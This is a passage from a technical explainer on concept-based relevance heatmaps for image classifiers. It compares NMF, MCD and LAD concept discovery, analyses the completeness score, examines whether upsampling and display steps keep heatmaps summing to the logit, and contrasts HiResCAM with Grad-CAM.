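Each row of *P* is a concept, a single direction in feature space. *S* contains the amount of each concept in each cell, and *U* is the remainder. The recommended method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), makes *U* as small as possible while keeping every entry of *S* and *P* at zero or above. This suits networks whose last layer outputs no negative values. For a new image, the method keeps *P* fixed and recalculates only *S*.

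Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with two alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the features vary most. K-means sorts the feature vectors into clusters, each around a centre, and so describes each cell by a single cluster. They rebuilt the features from 5 to 50 concepts per class and checked how well this preserved the network's predictions. PCA did best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst.

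PCA preserved the predictions best, but its concepts were clearly harder for people to recognise. In a study, 157 participants each saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA, compared with 20% for guessing. The gap between NMF and k-means was too small to be statistically reliable in this case.

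NMF usually starts from random values, and different starting values can lead to different concepts, which is one of the objections Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) raise in *TraNCE*. Two runs on the same network can therefore produce two sets of heatmaps, both of which add up exactly. Their larger objection is that weighted sums of directions are too simple to capture the relationships among features. They instead use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the features and rebuilds them through non-linear steps. This may describe the features better, but a non-linear reconstruction does not generally split into one additive part per concept, which a relevance heatmap requires. The objection to weighted sums is also weaker at the last convolutional layer than at earlier ones, because the rest of the network treats the features there linearly.

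### Clusters that become subspaces

MCD also starts from the features, but looks for subspaces. The user first chooses the images, which can come from one class or from the whole training set. Vielhaben and colleagues then take a random sample of the feature vectors and proceed as follows:

1. They write each feature vector as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. A vector that lies in a plane needs only two others from that plane, whereas vectors from elsewhere would usually have to be more numerous. The weights therefore tend to pick out vectors from the same subspace.
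2. They discard outliers, which are vectors that need unusually large weights, and fit the rest again. The cut-off is at the 75th percentile, so this step sets aside about a quarter of the sample.
3. They treat the size of the weights between two vectors as a measure of similarity and apply spectral clustering, which divides the vectors into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The user can set the number of groups or let the algorithm look for a natural break.
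4. They run PCA on each group separately and keep as many principal directions as a standard estimate of the group's dimension suggests. These directions are the basis of one concept.

The first three steps are called sparse subspace clustering. Its advantage over k-means is that it does not depend on distance. A faint wheel and a distinct wheel may have feature vectors that point the same way but differ greatly in length. K-means may separate these vectors because they are far apart, but they belong to the same subspace because each is a multiple of the other.

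### The completeness score

To decide how many concepts are enough, Vielhaben and colleagues use a completeness score, written η. They split the class weight vector **w** into a part within the span of all the concepts and a part $\mathbf{w}^{\perp}$ perpendicular to it:

$$\eta = 1-\frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\perp}|^{2}}{|\mathbf{w}|^{2}}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts together cover the class weights completely, and 0 means they don't cover them at all.

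η measures how much of the class weights the concepts cover, not their share of any one image's logit, although the paper describes it as the fraction of the model's prediction that the concepts cover. In the police van example with stripes as the only concept, **w** is (1, 1) and its uncovered part is (0, 1), so η is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. But stripes account for the whole score of a cell with features (1, 0) and none of the score of a cell with features (0, 0.8). Over the example's four cells, they account for 0.9 of 1.55, or 58%. In the real police van photograph, MCD's five concepts also had an η of about 0.5, but they contributed more than the whole logit because the remainder contributed negatively.

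A list of concepts can also have a low η and still preserve the predictions. With 30 or more concepts per class, ICE's approximation lost only 2–5% in accuracy, while in the MCD study it took almost 150 principal directions to reach an η of 0.5. The two studies used differently trained versions of ResNet-50, which may explain part of the difference. But η also counts class weights along directions in which the images of that class hardly vary, and those weights do little to distinguish one image from another.

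### How many concepts does it take?

Vielhaben and colleagues compared three ways of finding concepts on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. For each class they added concepts until η reached 0.5. In the table, the total number of dimensions is approximate because it is the product of the two columns before it. The last column gives the average angle between the concepts of a class in radians, where a right angle is 1.57.

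| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.19 |
| k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.83 |
| Single principal directions | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 1.57 |

k-means needed the fewest concepts, but the researchers found them very broad and hard to tell apart. With principal directions, one concept covered most of the object and the others were barely active. Sparse subspace clustering fell between the two. In a photograph of a golden retriever, for example, it separated the head from the fur.

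Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that ICE needs about 30 times as many concepts as MCD. Their comparison unfairly disadvantages ICE by using PCA, while Zhang and colleagues recommended NMF. The result also depends on counting concepts rather than dimensions. The score η depends only on the space that all the concepts span together, so dividing the same directions into fewer, larger groups leaves it unchanged. The principal directions needed the fewest dimensions in total, about 147 against 212 for MCD. Grouping them into five concepts of about 30 dimensions each would give the same η with as few maps as MCD.

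MCD's main advantage is that it groups the directions. Five maps are far easier to read than 147, provided that each shows something coherent. But a single map combines about 44 directions, and their contributions can cancel out within a cell without the map showing it.

On average, a random subspace of 212 dimensions covers 212/2,048, or about 10%, of the squared length of any given vector in this network's feature space. MCD's concepts covered 50%, so they are much closer to the class weights than chance would make them. But η is hard to interpret without the number of dimensions, because 1,024 random directions would also reach about 0.5.

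The number of concepts that is enough for one network may not be enough for another. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts had an η of 0.89 in the original ResNet-50, 0.49 in the same architecture with the newer training, and 0.84 in Swin-T, a vision transformer that also averages its final features. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts in the newer ResNet-50 covered less of the class weights than 3 did in the original.

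Vielhaben and colleagues infer that the newer training gives the feature space a richer structure. It may instead leave more of the class weights outside the directions in which the features of a class vary, and η cannot distinguish between these explanations. The example images do not settle the question either, because the paper first describes the original network's concepts (roughly car body, windows, roof, wheels and street) as narrower than the newer version's, then calls them broader in its summary.

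### Finer concepts and ready-made names

MCD leaves the user to work out what each cluster means, and recent methods try to make that easier. HU-MCD, the 2025 variant, clusters the features of image regions outlined by a segmentation model, so each concept tends to correspond to a visible thing. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises the results as coarse, reporting that HU-MCD finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The method separates commercial airplanes from military aircraft, and landing from flying. Finer concepts make an explanation more specific but divide the score among more maps.

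*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* introduced language-anchored decomposition (LAD) in July 2026. LAD starts with concept names. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the image and uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well each marked image matches each description. The scores give a rough map for each description.

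ICE learns both the amounts and the directions, whereas LAD fixes the amounts to CLIP's maps and learns only the directions, choosing those that best rebuild the classifier's features from the maps. For a new image, LAD keeps the directions and recalculates the amounts from the classifier's features. The classifier does not change, and fitting a class takes 0.03 seconds once the maps exist.

The paper tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 and compared it with ICE, CRAFT and FACE, which are all based on NMF. On a deletion score, which is higher when removing the top concepts damages the prediction more, FACE scored 0.939, LAD 0.902, CRAFT 0.808 and ICE 0.545. On an insertion score, which measures how well the top concepts restore the prediction, LAD scored highest at 0.973, ahead of FACE at 0.952. FACE's advantage on deletion is unsurprising because it adjusts its concepts to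 reproduce the classifier's outputs, while LAD uses only the features.

When the researchers let the amounts vary freely, as in ordinary NMF, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 and accuracy did not change. They conclude that language helps the method find directions that matter to the classifier. The test shows that fixing the amounts to CLIP's maps makes a large difference, but it can't establish that the names are right because it has no condition with fixed but wrong names, such as descriptions from another class. The names also affect only the fitting. When LAD recalculates the amounts for a new image, nothing forces the map for "pointy ears" to fall on the ears.

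On photographs of skin lesions, the concepts had sensible medical names and coherent maps, but removing them left most of the classifier's evidence in place. The deletion score was only 0.418, though this was still higher than for CRAFT and FACE. The maps for concepts such as "fluid filled" and "irregular shape" highlighted a ring around the edge of the lesion and left the interior largely dark, although the interior's texture matters most for a diagnosis.

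Schmalwasser and colleagues found a related problem with names from models such as CLIP. They trained concept detectors on the synthetic images with labels from several sources. When they flipped 25% of the correct labels at random, the detectors still reached 98% accuracy, because random errors average out. With labels from CLIP, accuracy was only 56%, because CLIP's mistakes were systematic and the detectors learned them. The images showed simple shapes on a white background, unlike the photographs that CLIP was trained on, and CLIP may well do better on ordinary images. But if a labelling model regularly applies the label "boat" to images that contain water, the concept called "boat" will include the same error.

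### Labelled or discovered?

Labelled concepts are easier to use. Their names are the same in every image and network, so you can check whether two classifiers both rely on "shoe" to recognise a shoe shop. They suit someone who already suspects a particular cause and can collect examples of it. But an explanation can include only concepts in the dictionary, and with a remainder of 65.9%, the real reason could easily be missing from it.

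Discovered concepts are better for finding unexpected causes, because they come from the features of the network under study. They also appear to cover more, although IBD's remainder and η are not strictly comparable. Their weakness is that someone has to interpret them, usually from a handful of images in which the concept is strongest. Vielhaben and colleagues add nothing to make concepts easier to understand, since that could make a network look more interpretable than it is. The completeness relation would still hold if the names they gave to the five concepts in the police van were wrong.

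## Does enlarging the maps to image size keep the sum intact?

A 7 × 7 heatmap must be enlarged to 224 × 224 to overlay it on the photograph. Vielhaben and colleagues write that upsampling preserves the completeness relation, but they give no proof. Under this relation, the maps add up to the class activation map at each place, and their averages over the whole image add up to the logit without its bias. Any ordinary interpolation preserves the sum at each place. Whether it preserves the averages depends on how the software treats the border of the grid.

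### The sum at each pixel

Interpolation gives each pixel a weighted sum of the values in nearby cells. Write $a_{pc}$ for the weight of cell *c* in pixel *p*, and $r^{\,l}_{c}$ for the contribution of concept *l* at cell *c*. The enlarged heatmap of the concept then has the value $\sum_c a_{pc}\,r^{\,l}_{c}$ at pixel *p*. The weights depend only on the positions of the pixel and the cell, so they are the same for every map. Adding up the enlarged maps of all the concepts and the remainder gives

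$$\sum_{l}\sum_{c}a_{pc}\,r^{\,l}_{c}=\sum_{c}a_{pc}\sum_{l}r^{\,l}_{c}=\sum_{c}a_{pc}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi_{c})$$

The right-hand side is the enlarged class activation map at that pixel. The proof holds for any values of the weights, so it covers nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, provided every map is enlarged with the same method and settings.

For example, in a row of two cells, stripes might contribute 4 in the left cell and 0 in the right, and windows −2 and 2, so the class activation map is 2 in both. Linear interpolation enlarges the row to four pixels. The two outer pixels lie beyond the centres of the cells, so they take the value of the nearest cell. The two inner pixels lie a quarter and three quarters of the way from the left centre to the right one, so the second pixel of the stripes map is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3.

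| Map | Two cells | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4, 0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Windows | −2, 2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |
| Class activation map | 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The two enlarged maps add up to 2 at every pixel.

With MCD or IBD, enlarging the feature vectors first and then computing the contributions would give the same result, because both steps are linear. The order does matter for concept activation maps, which show lengths. If a concept's parts in two neighbouring cells have length 1 but point in opposite directions, the enlarged activation map is 1 all the way across, whereas enlarging the vectors first gives a length that falls to zero halfway.

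### The average over the image

Suppose the enlarged map has *P* pixels and the grid has *N* cells. The average over the pixels is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\sum_{c}a_{pc}\,r^{\,l}_{c}=\sum_{c}\frac{A_c}{P}\,r^{\,l}_{c},\qquad A_c=\sum_{p}a_{pc}$$

where $A_c$ is the total weight of cell *c* in the enlarged map. The average over the cells gives each cell a weight of 1/*N*. The two averages agree for every possible map only if $A_c=P/N$ for each cell, which means that all cells count equally.

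Bilinear interpolation meets this condition if it enlarges by a whole-number factor *k*, treats pixels and cells as small squares with their values at the centres, and gives pixels beyond the outermost centres the value of the nearest cell (clamping). In one row with *k* = 32, 32 pixels lie symmetrically between the centres of two neighbouring cells. Each pixel and its mirror image across the midpoint together give each of the two cells a weight of 1, so the 16 pairs give each cell a weight of 16. An inner cell has a neighbour on both sides, for a total of 32. An end cell has only one neighbour, but the 16 pixels beyond its centre take its value, so its total is also 32. The argument works for any *k*. If *k* is odd, one pixel falls on each centre, and half of it counts towards each side. In two dimensions the row and column weights multiply, so every cell has a total weight of *k*², which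 equals *P*/*N*.

Another rule, called aligning the corners, places the first and last pixels exactly on the centres of the first and last cells. The PyTorch forum thread *What we should use align_corners = False* explains that this rule treats pixels as points and lines up the corner points, while the other treats them as squares and lines up the outer edges. With aligned corners, no pixels lie beyond the outermost centres, so the border cells lose weight. Enlarging 7 cells to 224 pixels this way puts the centres 223/6 ≈ 37.2 pixels apart instead of 32. In one row, an inner cell then has a total weight of 37.2 and an end cell only 19.1.

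The *Resize* specification in ONNX, an open format for exchanging neural networks, gives formulas for these rules and several others. The table applies three of them to an enlargement from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 with bilinear interpolation. The last three columns show how much each cell counts relative to its proper weight.

| Rule | Position of pixel *i* on the grid | Corner cells | Other border cells | Inner cells |
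|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pixel centres | (*i* + 0.5)/32 − 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aligned corners | 6*i*/223 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| Asymmetric | *i*/32 | 0.27 to 2.20 | 0.52 or 1.48 | 1 |

The asymmetric rule gives the top-left corner the least weight and the bottom-right corner the most. It matches what torchsample's *About Align Corners* describes as a mistake in the first version of TensorFlow, which shifted enlarged images up and to the left and repeated the last row and column.

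Aligning the corners when enlarging the maps would overstate the contribution of concepts in the middle of the photograph, where the main object usually is, and understate that of concepts near the border, such as sky or street. In the police van photograph, it would probably shrink the negative remainder, which lay mainly in the background, so the pixel average would overstate the logit. The maps would still add up at every pixel, so checking the sum there would not reveal the error.

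An example in PyTorch's *Upsample* documentation doubles the height and width of a 3 × 3 grid that contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The grid's average stays at 1.11 under the default setting but rises to 1.33 with aligned corners, which give more weight to the central cell, where the 4 is.

### What common software does

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, aligned corners by default up to version 0.3.1 and now uses half-pixel centres. CSAILVision's *IBD*, the inventors' demonstration code for IBD, was written for version 0.3.1. A script that uses PyTorch's bilinear upsampling without specifying how to treat the corners can therefore produce different maps in that version and in a current one.

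OpenCV, a standard library for image processing, resizes images with bilinear interpolation by default, according to its *Geometric Image Transformations* documentation. The documentation does not specify where the pixel centres lie, but in the copy of the source code that DragonFly BSD hosts, the resizing function computes positions with the half-pixel formula and clamps them at the border. The current defaults of both libraries therefore preserve the average when the enlargement factor is a whole number.

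Other enlargement factors do little harm when they are large. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to 500 × 500 pixels with half-pixel centres shifts no cell's weight by more than about 0.01%. Bicubic interpolation, which draws on four cells in each direction, is slightly worse. With PyTorch's coefficient, corner cells count about 4% too little, and the cells diagonally next to them about 4% too much.

More seriously, bicubic interpolation can overshoot the range of the cell values. In one of ONNX's examples, enlarging a grid with values from 1 to 16 produces a map with values from 0.47 to 16.53. On a relevance heatmap, the same effect can put a faint negative ring around a strong positive patch, although no cell there has a negative contribution. Bilinear interpolation always stays within the range of the cell values.

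None of these differences matters for a concept's share of the logit if one calculates it from the 49 cells before enlarging anything.

### Display steps that break the sum

Most of the error in the sum arises after the enlargement, when software prepares the maps for display. The table shows the effect of four common preparation steps on the two-cell example, where the correct sum is 2 at every pixel.

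| Step applied to each map | Stripes | Windows | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 1, 0 | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Replace negative values with zero | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 2 |
| Divide by the map's own maximum | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 |
| Replace values below 1.5 with zero | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 0, 2 |
| Keep only the strongest concept at each pixel | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |

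**Removing negative values** hides the evidence against the class. The windows contribute nothing on balance because their −2 and 2 cancel out, but after this step they seem to count only in favour. Converting a map to an ordinary 8-bit image also removes negative values, since that format stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255. The result also depends on the order of the steps. Removing the −2 before enlarging turns the windows map into 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2, while removing negative values after enlarging gives 0, 0, 1, 2.

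Scaling each map separately removes the information about which concept matters more. In this example, the stripes map peaks at 4 and the windows map at 2, but after scaling both peak at 1. The sum of the scaled maps increases from left to right, although the class activation map is flat.

After enlarging a class activation map, the medical imaging library MONAI rescales it so that its minimum becomes 1 and its maximum becomes 0. A later version keeps this as the default. A single rescaled map still shows which places scored higher. Applied to concept maps, however, the rescaling would turn a contribution of zero into 1 in the stripes map and 0.5 in the windows map, so the same colour would represent different contributions in the two maps.

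Thresholding makes sense when the values don't need to add up. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, for example, used it to draw boxes around objects. In an explanation, a threshold hides weak contributions that may be large in total because they cover a wide area. Contour lines guide the eye better because they leave the values beneath them unchanged. Vielhaben and colleagues draw them at 0.4 and 0.5 on their activation maps.

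**Keeping only the strongest concept at each pixel** produces a clean picture with one label per region, but discards every other concept's contribution at that pixel. Vielhaben and colleagues used a similar method to choose which regions to delete in their experiments. They assigned each pixel to the concept with the highest activation, then pooled each concept's relevance heatmap over its own region.

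In the two-cell example, suppose each unit of a concept changes the score by one point. The activations are then 4, 3, 1, 0 for stripes and 2 at every pixel for windows, so stripes get the left half and windows the right. Each concept's relevance heatmap, summed within its own half, gives 7 for stripes and 3 for windows, whereas the complete maps sum to 8 and 0. The sums within the halves are acceptable for deciding what to delete first, which was the purpose of the scores. As an account of the logit, they would attribute to windows a contribution that windows did not make.

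### A way to draw the maps

The following procedure keeps the sum intact:

1. Calculate the heatmap of every concept and of the remainder on the original grid. Average each one over the cells and print the result beside its map, along with the bias and the logit.
2. Enlarge all the maps and the class activation map with the same function and settings. Bilinear interpolation with half-pixel centres is a good choice. Store the values as floating-point numbers, which can be negative and fractional.
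3. Find the largest absolute value in any of these maps and call it *M*. Use one colour scale from −*M* to *M* for all of them, with a neutral colour at zero and two clearly different colours for positive and negative values.
4. Show the remainder at the same size and on the same scale as the concepts. If there are too many concepts to display, add the smaller maps together into one called "other concepts" instead of leaving them out.
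5. Subtract the sum of the enlarged maps from the enlarged class activation map. The difference should be zero at every pixel, apart from tiny rounding errors.

In the two-cell example, *M* is 4. The stripes map would fade from full strength to neutral, the windows map would change from half-strength negative to half-strength positive, and the class activation map would be half-strength positive throughout. The printed averages would be 2, 0 and 2.

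On a shared scale, a weak concept may be nearly invisible next to a strong one, which is usually the right impression. A second copy of the weak concept's map, with a stated magnification such as "× 5", can show its pattern. Printing the photograph in grey or beside the maps also helps, since its colours would otherwise mix with those of the overlay.

### Enlargement adds no detail

Interpolation computes all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 heatmap from 49 numbers. Two objects within one cell's 32 × 32 pixels share a single value per concept. The smooth outlines in the enlarged map come from the interpolation formula. In the two-cell example, the map for windows changes sign halfway between the two centres because the cells have the values −2 and 2, regardless of where the edge of the window is in the photograph.

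Nearest-neighbour interpolation makes this limit visible. It fills each cell's square with one value, and with a whole-number factor it preserves both the sum and the average. The result looks crude, but viewers are unlikely to mistake the edge of a square for the edge of an object such as a wheel. Vielhaben and colleagues enlarged the activation maps of Swin-T, a vision transformer, only to 14 × 14. Even the squares can suggest too much precision, because the pixels beneath a cell are not necessarily the ones it responded to.

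A map shows finer detail only if the grid it is computed on is finer. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a GoogLeNet modified to have a finer grid had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% on the validation images, compared with 49.3% for the original GoogLeNet, although the original was better at classification. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the grid's resolution, but the modified network also had an extra convolutional layer and further training, so resolution may not be the only reason.

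Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe enlarged heatmaps as an approximate way to show a concept. In FaCT, their modified classifier, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and adds no bias. Multiplying these matrices together divides a concept's activation exactly among the image's pixels, without interpolation. This requires a network built from such layers, so it cannot replace upsampling for an ordinary ResNet-50.

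### Learned upsamplers

FeatUp and LoftUp are neural networks that use the original image to enlarge feature maps, so that edges in the features follow edges in the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used LoftUp to get detailed features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They used these features to measure whether a concept picks out similar things in different images, not to divide up a logit.

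Such a tool keeps the sum at each pixel if it takes a weighted sum of the cells, with weights that depend only on the photograph and are the same for every channel, because the proof for ordinary interpolation still applies. One version of FeatUp is built around a filter of this kind, and the filter alone would keep the sum. Some upsamplers also use the features to choose the weights. They keep the sum if the weights are calculated once, from the complete feature map, and applied to every concept's heatmap. Running the upsampler separately on each concept's part of the features would produce different weights for each part, and the results would generally not add up.

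LoftUp is a transformer that passes the features through non-linear layers, and the other version of FeatUp trains a small network for each photograph. Neither is linear in the features, so enlarging the parts separately and then adding them is not equivalent to enlarging the whole.

One can avoid the problem by enlarging the complete feature map first and then splitting the feature vector at each pixel. With MCD's split, the contributions at a pixel then add up to the dot product of the enlarged feature vector and the class weights, whichever upsampler is used. But the average of these dot products over all pixels need not equal the logit without its bias, because the classifier averaged the original 49 feature vectors, not the enlarged ones. The difference is easy to calculate and should be shown with the maps.

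A map made this way may have a crisp outline around a wheel, but the upsampler derives that outline from the photograph. The classifier's score still depends on the features only through their average over the 7 × 7 grid, so the sharper edge is not evidence that the classifier located the wheel more precisely.

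## What if the network does not end in averaging and one linear layer?

The completeness relation is exact if only linear operations lie between the chosen layer and the logit. A linear operation multiplies the features by fixed numbers and adds up the results, possibly with a constant that counts as part of the bias. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore compute relevance heatmaps only at the last hidden layer, although their activation maps work at any layer.

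The same condition ensures that each contribution equals the drop in the logit from deleting that concept's part of the features. In some networks that break the condition, the sum still holds but the contributions no longer equal these drops, so the maps can mislead even though they add up correctly.

### Networks that qualify

Most modern convolutional classifiers meet the condition. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all average their last feature map and apply one linear layer.

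Swin transformers also end in averaging and one linear layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's feature vector with information from other patches. Swin normalises the final vectors before averaging them. Normalising is not linear, because it divides each vector by the spread of its own values, so the split has to start from the normalised vectors. Vielhaben and colleagues reported a completeness score for Swin-T, the smallest Swin transformer.

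Many other vision transformers use a class token, an extra feature vector that does not correspond to any place in the image. Their classifier uses only this token, so the patches' final vectors have no effect on the logit and every cell's contribution would be zero. In earlier layers the patches affect the token, but through attention, which is not linear.

The order of operations can also matter. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, averages first and then normalises, using a divisor that depends on all the concepts together. If the divisor is treated as a constant for a given image, the logit is again a sum of contributions. But deleting a concept would change the divisor, so the drop in the logit would differ from the contribution on the map.

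### One linear layer without averaging

Some networks skip the averaging and connect the whole grid to a single linear layer. With 7 × 7 cells and 2,048 channels, each class has 100,352 weights, which form a separate weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{xy}$ for each cell. The logit and the contribution of concept *l* are

$$\text{logit}-b=\sum_{x,y}\mathbf{w}_{xy}\cdot\phi_{xy},\qquad r^{\,l}_{xy}=\phi^{l}_{xy}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{xy}$$

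The split remains exact. The only change to the completeness relation is that the logit is now the sum of the contributions over the cells instead of their average.

But the maps are harder to summarise. If the weight for stripes is 2 in the centre and −1 in a corner, three units of stripes contribute 6 in the centre and −3 in the corner. No single number can show whether stripes favour the class, and the completeness score would need a separate value for each cell.

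Adding up the concepts and the remainder at each cell gives a map called HiResCAM. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) defines it as each feature multiplied by its gradient, summed over the channels. The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as the feature changes. In a linear layer, each gradient is the feature's weight, so the products are the same terms that the network adds up to compute the logit. The paper uses this to prove that the map shows exactly which cells raised the score in any network that ends in one linear layer, with or without averaging.

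### Why maximum pooling breaks the split

Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each channel instead of the average. Suppose a network has two cells and two channels. One unit of stripes is (1, 0) in those channels, and one unit of striped windows is (1, 1). The left cell contains three units of stripes, and the right cell contains two units of each concept.

| | Left cell | Right cell | Average | Maximum |
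|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Striped windows | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sum of the two rows above | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | (3.5, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Complete features | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | (3.5, 1) | (4, 2) |

The last two rows agree with averaging but not with maximum pooling, because the largest amount of stripes is in the left cell while the largest total is in the right one. If both class weights are 1, the score is 6, but pooling the concepts separately gives 3 and 4, which add up to 7.

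For a single image, counting only the cells that supplied the maxima restores the sum. HiResCAM does this automatically because the gradient is zero everywhere else. Here the right cell supplies both maxima, so stripes contribute 2 and striped windows contribute 4. Deleting the stripes does lower the score by 2, but deleting the striped windows lowers it by only 3, because the left cell's stripes then supply the maximum in the first channel. The map doesn't show this because it assigns no contribution to the left cell.

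A ReLU causes the same problem because it takes the maximum of a value and zero. VGG16 fails the condition because it has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and maximum pooling still behave linearly for very small changes to the features. Gradient times feature then adds up to the logit minus a term that comes from the biases of the later layers and varies from image to image. Draelos and Carin therefore offer no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers. B-cos networks, which have no biases, allow an exact sum from any layer.

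### Grad-CAM's single coefficient

Grad-CAM is a popular way to draw a class activation map for any convolutional network. It averages the gradients over all *N* cells, which leaves one coefficient per channel, and uses these coefficients in place of the class weights:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial\phi_{xy}},\qquad \text{map}_{xy}=\boldsymbol{\alpha}\cdot\phi_{xy}$$

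Software then usually removes the negative values and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

The averaging discards any difference in how the network uses its cells. Suppose a network has a single channel, for stripes, with the value 1 in the left cell and 5 in the right. One version weights the left cell by 4 and the right by 0. The other averages the two cells and multiplies the result by 4.

| | Left cell | Right cell | Sum | Logit |
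|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the right cell: HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ignores the right cell: Grad-CAM | 2 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Averages both cells: HiResCAM | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Averages both cells: Grad-CAM | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Grad-CAM gives the same map for both networks, although one of them does not use the brightest cell in the map. In the network that averages, the gradient is the same at every cell, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same pattern.

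IBD has a variant for networks without a final average. It splits Grad-CAM's coefficient vector instead of the class weights, so its concept maps and remainder add up to the Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed. That map need not add up to the logit, as the second row of the table shows. The coefficient vector depends on the image, so IBD has to select concepts and fit their coefficients again for each image. Two photographs of the same class can then get different concepts, so IBD no longer gives a single explanation of the class. MCD's subspaces stay fixed, so it seems better to keep them and, at each cell, multiply each concept's part of the features by the gradient there. This splits the HiResCAM map by concept.

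Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2012 collection, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the actual contributions for all 20 classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees, because HiResCAM computes the actual contributions.

Grad-CAM's maps looked better even though they were less accurate. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. With ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the true outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). So a concept map that neatly covers a wheel may still be wrong about what contributed to the score.

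### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested what happens when part of an image cannot affect the score. They modified VGG16 so that its last convolutional layer produced a 14 × 14 grid, then permanently set to zero all the weights that connected the grid's bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. The remaining five rows still respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, 24% of its area, could not affect the score. The network still put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

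They then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blocked part. Each image in one set combined strips from two ImageNet photographs, and the other set came from an image generator. The score was the Euclidean length of the vector of heatmap values in the blocked region, as a percentage of the length for the whole map. A map of uniform brightness would score about 49.

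Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the combined photographs and 21.6 on the generated images. Six related methods scored between 18.5 and 55.8. EigenCAM, the worst of them, was no better than a uniform map. Only HiResCAM scored zero, because it uses a separate gradient for each cell and the gradients in the bottom nine rows are all zero.

HiResCAM has the opposite problem. Its enlarged maps are blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no effect on the score. The other blank pixels can still influence the score through cells higher up. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells the later layers used, but not which pixels mattered.

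A concept map based on Grad-CAM's coefficients would have the same fault as Grad-CAM. If wheels appeared in the blocked region, the map for wheels could be bright there, and the concept maps would still add up to the Grad-CAM map in every cell.

The fault cannot occur at the last layer of a network that averages. Such a network applies the same weights to every cell, so a single coefficient per channel is correct, and the bottom rows have no separate weights to set to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM tends to highlight a blocked region in a simple, untrained network with one linear layer. They note that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet, but their proof does not apply to ResNet's last feature map, because ResNet averages before that layer and their simple network does not. Grad-CAM can still go wrong at ResNet's earlier layers, since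 the convolutions and ReLUs that follow can treat the cells differently.

### Measuring from a reference

Doumanoglou and colleagues' method, Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), learns a matching detector and direction for each concept. It can find concepts at earlier layers, though its contribution maps are more restricted. It learns the concepts partly from how the rest of the network responds to changed features, and the rest of the network need not be linear.

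EDDP builds a separate baseline, or reference feature map, for each image. It moves every feature vector along the encoding directions until all the detectors are at their thresholds. Training adjusts these directions to make the network's prediction at such points as uncertain as possible. After the move, a ReLU removes any negative values, since the next layer normally never receives them. This shifts some detectors off their thresholds, so the formula has to subtract their readings.

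Write $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the encoding direction of concept *i* and $a_{i,xy}$ for its detector's reading above or below the threshold at one cell, with $a^{0}_{i,xy}$ for the reading in the reference. The value on the concept contribution map is

$$m_{i,xy}=(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)\,(a_{i,xy}-a^{0}_{i,xy})$$

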